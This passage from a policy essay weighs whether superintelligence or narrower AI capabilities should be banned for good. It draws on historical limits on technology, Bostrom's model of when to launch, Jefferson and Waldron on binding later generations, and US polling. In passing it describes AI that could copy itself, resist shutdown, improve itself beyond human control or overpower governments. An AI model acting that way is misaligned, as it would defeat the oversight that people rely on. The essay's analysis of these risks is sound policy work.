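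Both lists have the opposite weakness as well, because someone who looks for restraint will find it. Neither Maas nor Grace claims a success rate for limits in general, and nobody could calculate one without also counting the cases in which people tried to hold back and failed. Some of Maas's examples also have little to do with danger. Early electric cars lost ground to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Mechanised sawmills went unbuilt in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. (This last case does suggest that an expected prohibition can deter investors even when it doesn't exist.)

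AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. A case counts only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Few of the six cases clearly pass. Nixon gave up little of military value, and nobody has had a strong reason to mine Antarctica. Embryo researchers have passed the test since 2016. Norway probably passes too, since it keeps its promise on landmines despite bordering Russia. Grace also notes that some banned weapons may not be very useful.

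A record of compliance can also be wrong. In 1978 the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success, because few outsiders knew what Biopreparat was doing.

### How far AI resembles these cases

In the six cases, a limit's survival most closely matched how little anyone could gain by breaking it. The 14-day rule and the Antarctic ban lasted while breaking them was impossible or unprofitable. The Asilomar restrictions loosened as the field became lucrative, and five countries left the landmine treaty when they felt they needed mines. By this measure, AI is a poor candidate for lasting limits, because companies expect large profits from it and governments regard it as a source of military power. Maas adds that many abandoned projects, such as the atomic aircraft, offered no income until they were complete, whereas AI developers can sell each model while they build the next.

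Some limits held partly because violations were hard to hide. A mining operation in Antarctica would be easy to spot, and embryo researchers want to publish their results. The Soviet Union, however, could conceal fermenters for biological weapons in what looked like a vaccine factory. Violations of a limit on AI would be somewhere between these cases in visibility, as long as training the most capable models takes large data centres. Visibility also didn't keep Poland in the landmine treaty, because Poland was willing to leave openly.

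Disgust at biological weapons is old and nearly universal. Feelings about AI are more mixed, partly because hundreds of millions of people use and like it. Many people fear losing control of superintelligence, but they can't picture it as easily as a plague or a child who has lost a leg to a mine. A serious accident could change this. It could also persuade governments that they need stronger AI for defence, as the war in Ukraine persuaded five governments that they needed mines.

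The availability of substitutes is the most hopeful of the four features. Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he renounced biological ones, and drug makers can use mirror molecules without creating mirror bacteria. If Aguirre is right that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from less capable AI, existing and specialised systems could substitute for superintelligence. But a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals would not accept them.

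The optimistic reading of this history is that technologies are less inevitable than they look at the time. In the 1960s many experts expected dozens of nuclear powers, but today there are nine. Restraint came from many sources, including treaties, budgets, professional norms and rivalries between departments, so a society that wants to hold AI back doesn't have to rely on a single perfect ban. Maas concludes only that people should be somewhat less pessimistic, and doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy or that it is currently the best policy.

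The pessimistic reading is that AI lacks most of the conditions that made limits on other technologies work, and that partial success may not be enough. Abandoning three-quarters of nuclear programmes made the world safer, and a laboratory that exceeded the 14-day limit on embryo research by a day would harm very few people. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a single developer that ignored the ban could cause the harm everyone else had held back to prevent.

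The pessimistic reading seems stronger for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and the optimistic one for narrower limits. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspectors, but it resembles the limits that lasted because neither military gains much by handing that decision to a machine and the idea repels most people.

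Supporters of a wider ban also have less time than their predecessors. Thirty-seven years passed between the first proposal of the 14-day rule and the experiments that tested it, and by then a dozen countries had put it into law. Mirror life may be a decade or more away. Some forecasters expect AI to automate its own research within a few years, and a limit adopted after that point would face its strongest pressure as soon as it took effect.

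## Whether any AI capability should be off-limits for good

Most of the prominent people who want to prohibit superintelligence would allow it eventually. Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, asks for a prohibition "for the foreseeable future" in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a treaty with no end date, but they write in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough". The Sanders–Casar bill is stricter, because it names no condition for lifting its ban. To justify that, its supporters must show either that no later discovery could make superintelligence acceptable or that leaving a way to lift the ban would be too risky.

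### Arguments for permanence

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that humanity may get only one chance with superintelligent AI. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he recalls that some physicists feared the first nuclear test in 1945 would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. But leading AI scientists, he writes, now report that nobody has a way to control systems more intelligent than people. A nuclear weapon also can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off.

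Browne signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and his comparison supports its conditional prohibition better than it supports a permanent ban. The physicists were right to go ahead once they had a good answer. An argument for a permanent ban must also show that one good answer may not be enough. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers build 100 of them with independent risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 63%. The best reply is that regulators could set a condition for the whole industry instead of for each system. Another reply, from Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), is that "good" superintelligence could detect and neutralise the bad kind. But a system that could stop every rival could probably also rule over people.

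Another argument for permanent limits is that case-by-case judgement becomes less reliable under pressure. Hunt describes AI companies that speed up because their competitors do, even though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said early in 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Officials reviewing systems under that pressure have to be right every time. If each yearly review has a 3% chance of approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such approval in 30 years is about 60%.

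The best reply is that pressure can also produce endless delay. Bostrom compares society to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time and says "not today." Decision-makers are also rarely very old or very ill, so each new group of leaders may have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one dominant body controlled the timing. The choice between a permanent ban and a temporary limit therefore depends heavily on how often reviewers would fail. In one of the earlier examples, a ban that never fails becomes better than a temporary limit once the temporary limit's chance of failure exceeds 0.36.

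Supporters also say that a clear line is easier to agree on. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues in the magazine Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. If nobody may build superintelligence, governments don't have to bargain over who may build how much. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks a rule that allows development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory, but that sensible criteria would be hard to specify precisely. Still, a ban is simple because it applies to everyone, and it doesn't have to be permanent to do that. Governments could agree just as simply that nobody may build superintelligence until all of them consent.

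The last argument doesn't weaken as safety research improves. RUSI's article warns that superintelligence would strip all states of their sovereignty, and OpenAI gives a related reason for its evolving limits, which is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. If a system always gave better advice than any minister on taxes, wars and court cases, voters who overruled it would make themselves worse off, and after a while they would stop. Elections would continue, but they would no longer decide much. Proof that the system was aligned would not remove this danger, since people would defer to it because its advice was good.

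One reply draws on two conditions for self-government that Kis (2009) sets out in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, partly following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Citizens must rule their officials "in the final analysis", and the community must treat every citizen with equal concern and respect. People already hand decisions to central banks and courts without ceasing to govern themselves, and an aligned system that they could dismiss might meet the same test. But it is doubtful that they could dismiss it in practice if their hospitals, farms and armies depended on it. This is probably the best argument for a permanent ban, but it relies on a prediction about dependence that could be wrong. A society might also knowingly choose such a system, and a permanent ban would overrule that choice.

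### The cost to people alive today

Bostrom's figure of 97%, the risk of extinction below which building superintelligence raises life expectancy, compares building it now with never building it. It is therefore an argument against permanence in particular. His model of timing gives a more useful result. The delay that maximises the expected remaining years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

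Here p is the risk of extinction if developers launch today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. With 20% it is about eight months, and with 5% it is zero. Under the formula, if the starting risk is above about 19%, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to that level. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, most of whom would have survived the launch.

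Many people would find a 19% risk of extinction intolerable, and they could reject several of the model's assumptions. It counts only people who are alive now, and it adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk figure could equally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Hardly anyone would accept killing 97% of people for certain so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years, but on that reading the simplest version of the model would favour it, because the average would be 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), compared with 40 today.

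Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. He also allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and this makes the best delay somewhat longer.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. The paper counts only the interests of existing people, and Haggstrom, who is 58 and one of them, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom has replied to critics that he would not necessarily endorse counting only existing people after weighing everything, and he treats that view as one voice in a "moral parliament". He also points out that governments usually count even fewer interests, since they care little about foreigners.

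The objection to a permanent ban holds even without Bostrom's more extreme figures. If superintelligence could eventually be made safe, a permanent ban would lead to deaths that it could have prevented, and more of them each year. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing briefly, typically for months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. Barnett's analysis supports stopping earlier, because he considers training such a system to be the irreversible step. A late pause is safe only if developers can hold a finished system securely, and OpenAI's experience in July 2026 gives little reason to assume that they can.

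### The cost to the far future

A ban could also prevent people from ever being born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that our local group of galaxy clusters contains about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could support about 10¹⁰ people around each. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, a 1,000-year ban loses a millionth of it, so the ban is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points.

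On Bostrom's view, a long ban would sacrifice almost none of humanity's potential, but a permanent ban could sacrifice nearly all of it. He counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails that potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. If a ban had a 2% chance of becoming impossible to lift and closing off most of the future, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns of a brief moratorium that hardens into a "de facto permaban".

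Supporters of a permanent ban have two good replies. First, the 2003 essay concerns advanced technology in general, and people might settle other stars without superintelligence, though much later. In that case, even a permanent ban would only delay settlement. Second, an ordinary statute is very unlikely to last for millions of years. The risk of stagnation would become serious if AI systems enforced the ban, and a tyrant could use the same systems to keep power. Anyone who thinks governments have no duty to bring possible people into existence can reject the argument about future people altogether, but not the one about people alive today.

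### Secret builders, surveillance and misplaced lines

Mindplex argues that a Western ban would give China the lead, and that rogue states and criminals would work in secret. It points to the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed and the main AI companies ignored. This shows that petitions are weak, but it is little evidence of how well laws with penalties would work. Bostrom worries that if a ban exempted national security, the work would move from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

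Persuasion's article replies that builders would find it hard to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, followed the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite pictures. For now, this is a good answer to the fear of criminal gangs, but a weaker one for governments, which can build on their own territory and refuse inspections. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force against any government that cheated, though they think leaders who understood the danger would not want to.

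Miotti expects that within a few years, the computing power needed to build banned AI might become too small to monitor. This is a bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a short one. Inspectors might eventually have to watch home computers, and Bostrom fears that the apparatus for doing so could push the world towards totalitarian government. He also warns that hardware and training methods could keep improving during a ban. Whoever then lifted or broke the ban could make a sudden leap in AI capability, and society would have no experience of the stages in between.

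Legislators could also set the limit in the wrong place. The proposed caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand. Bostrom argues that if a limit comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and resist a later one they need. A law could make the principle permanent and let an agency adjust the cap. This would protect against honest mistakes but not against a hostile official.

### The rights of later generations

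A permanent limit on AI would bind people who never agreed to it. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the claim that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy what it produces without using it up. He argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, and that each generation is related to the next as one independent nation is to another.

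Jefferson even calculates how long a law may last. A generation can bind itself until most of its adult members have died. He found from a French table of deaths that half of all people aged 21 or over would be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Every law and constitution should expire then, and enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". By that rule, a ban on superintelligence passed in 2027 would lapse in 2046 unless people chose to renew it. (His method gives odd results if lifespans change. If people lived for 1,400 years on average, as in Bostrom's model, half the adults would still be alive after about 970 years, and could bind newcomers for all that time.)

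Jefferson thought the power to repeal a law was not enough to protect later generations, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles. These problems help preserve a law that lasts until it is repealed, but they make it harder to keep one that expires unless renewed. Under the US Senate's present rules, AI companies would usually need the support of 60 senators to repeal a ban on superintelligence. If the ban expired every 19 years, they would need only 41 to block its renewal, which would be much easier to arrange.

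An old answer to Jefferson is that some burdens benefit people not yet born, such as a debt taken on to repel an invasion. A ban that prevented extinction would be a burden of that kind. But this argument justifies the ban only while the danger lasts.

The legal scholar Stephen Holmes defended inherited limits on different grounds. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a constitutional convention that pre-empts later consent. As Kis explains it, Holmes mainly argues that a group of people can't decide anything together until they have settled on a way of deciding. If anyone could reopen the procedure at any time, no decision would stand. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore help later generations to act. In *Passions and Constraint*, Holmes (1995) likewise argues that a limited government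 can be more powerful than an unlimited one.

Holmes's argument works well for rules about how to vote, but a ban on superintelligence removes one of the options people might vote for. The argument extends to such a ban only if superintelligence would destroy people's ability to make later decisions. A constitution might forbid a vote to abolish elections for the same reason.

*Precommitment and Disagreement* (Waldron, 1998) is the standard criticism of the idea that constitutions resemble Ulysses's ropes. Kis sets out two main objections by Waldron, a legal philosopher. The first is that Ulysses was one man who knew his judgement would fail, whereas a society contains many people who disagree in good faith. A majority in 2060 that wanted to build superintelligence might simply disagree with the majority of 2027, which has no special claim to speak for the society. The second is that Ulysses's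 crew had exact orders, while judges have to interpret broad principles. A court deciding whether a system "exceeds human performance" would be using its own judgement. Waldron adds that if the fear is that people will vote in a passing panic, a compulsory delay before the vote would be enough.

Waldron is right that changing one's mind does not prove weakness. His point about delay is less convincing for AI, because commercial and military pressure can last for decades, longer than any cooling-off period would.

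Kis accepts both of the differences from Ulysses but not Waldron's conclusion. He points out that the same differences would also be objections to elected parliaments, which Waldron defends, since a few hundred representatives often disagree with the voters and use their own judgement. Kis argues that even perfectly rational people have a reason to bind themselves to a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions. For superintelligence, an open review by people with no financial stake would probably do better than a choice made by one company under a deadline. This is another reason to commit more firmly to a procedure than to an outcome.

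In a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, Rothwell (2025) argues that both camps wrongly assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, people in 2060 aren't released from a ban just because they didn't choose it. They would still need to ask whether the ban was justified.

Building superintelligence would bind later generations too, and probably more tightly. If people in 2075 regret a ban their grandparents passed, they can repeal it and build superintelligence, perhaps with much better knowledge. They can do nothing if their grandparents built it and lost control. Jefferson's own premise that the living hold the earth in usufruct supports this comparison, because usufruct is a right to use something without ruining it. He objected to long debts because they let one generation consume what belonged to several.

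This seems a strong reply to anyone who cites the rights of later generations as a reason to build now. But it doesn't help the people who would die while the ban lasted, and it works only if the ban can be repealed. The more permanent its supporters made the ban, the more they would be doing to later generations what they accuse developers of doing.

### Comparing the candidates

A permanent limit gives up any benefit from a capability that later proves safe. In return, it may fail less often than a conditional prohibition, because it offers no procedure that people can corrupt. Let s be the probability that the capability proves safe, B its benefit in that case, d the reduction in the chance of failure, and L the loss if the limit fails. Permanence is better when

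d × L > s × B

As an illustration, suppose L is 1,000 and permanence reduces the chance of failure by one percentage point, so the left side is 10. For AI that can launch nuclear weapons by itself, s might be 5% and B might be 2, which makes the right side 0.1, so permanence is clearly better. For superintelligence, s might be 50% and B might be 100, which makes the right side 50, so permanence would have to reduce the chance of failure by more than five points. If L for superintelligence were 10,000 instead, a reduction of more than half a point would be enough.

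| Capability | Who would miss it | How clear the line is | Case for a permanent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons without a human order | Planners who want retaliation to survive a surprise attack | Clear in words, hard to inspect | Strong |
| Helping people make mass-casualty weapons | Researchers who work on defences | Unclear where ordinary biology begins | Strong, with licensed exceptions |
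| Improving itself without human control | Developers in a hurry | Depends on what counts as control | Fairly strong |
| Superintelligence as a whole | Possibly everyone | Disputed, and hard to test in advance | Weak; a conditional prohibition is easier to defend |

People lose little under the narrow limits because they can get most of the benefit in another way. A computer can warn of an attack while a person decides whether to order a response. Vaccine researchers can use a restricted system that the public can't access. Developers can let AI help with research while people approve each important step. Even Amodei, who rejects a general halt, wants the law to slow down AI that builds its successors. Later generations are also unlikely to resent a rule against AI helping terrorists make a plague.

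Superintelligence is harder to put off-limits for good than a specific capability because it is a level of general ability. It could include the power to design both plagues and cures, so a permanent ban would also give up the cures.

Narrow limits could, however, end up restricting general systems too. A general system could acquire a forbidden ability that its developers never intended, and they may not be able to show that the system will never use that ability. Enforcing the limits permanently might then require governments to hold back general systems until someone can show how to keep them within those limits. "Control" over self-improvement could also become a formality if people approved thousands of changes a day without understanding them, so regulators would need to define it by what reviewers can check.

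### What the public says about a ban

American polls show wide support for strict rules on advanced AI, but much less agreement on a ban. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

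The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The survey made respondents choose between two policies at a time, and its results appear in the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Common Dreams reported a September 2026 poll of US voters on the Sanders–Casar proposal. The University of Maryland asked about a narrower capability, weapons that kill without human control.

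| Poll | What people were asked to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No AI at or beyond human level until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% agreed |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
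| Common Dreams | A pause until guardrails exist, together with a complete ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds agreed |
| University of Maryland | A treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 74% in favour |

Support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. In the same AI Policy Institute survey, 21% chose a ban over safety standards, but 63% chose a temporary ban over no rules. Quoting either figure alone, even accurately, could mislead people.

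The Future of Life Institute's result supports a conditional prohibition, since it concerns AI that nobody has yet proved safe. The institute also campaigns on the issue, and published the Statement on Superintelligence in the same month. The September poll included a complete ban but combined it with a pause that would end once guardrails were in place, so someone who wanted the guardrails but had doubts about the ban might still have said yes.

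The Maryland survey is more informative because it presented arguments for and against the treaty before asking for a decision. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). This fits the view that people can agree more easily on narrow limits, although a treaty on weapons and a law on superintelligence differ in many other ways.

Opinion also changes, so any single poll is a poor basis for a rule meant to last for generations. Support for the weapons treaty has fallen from 81% in 2024, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI, which had improved for two years, had worsened, especially among young adults. The polls also can't show how dangerous superintelligence would be or what people in other countries want. To measure support for permanence, a pollster would have to ask whether the ban should remain even if scientists agreed that superintelligence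 was safe.
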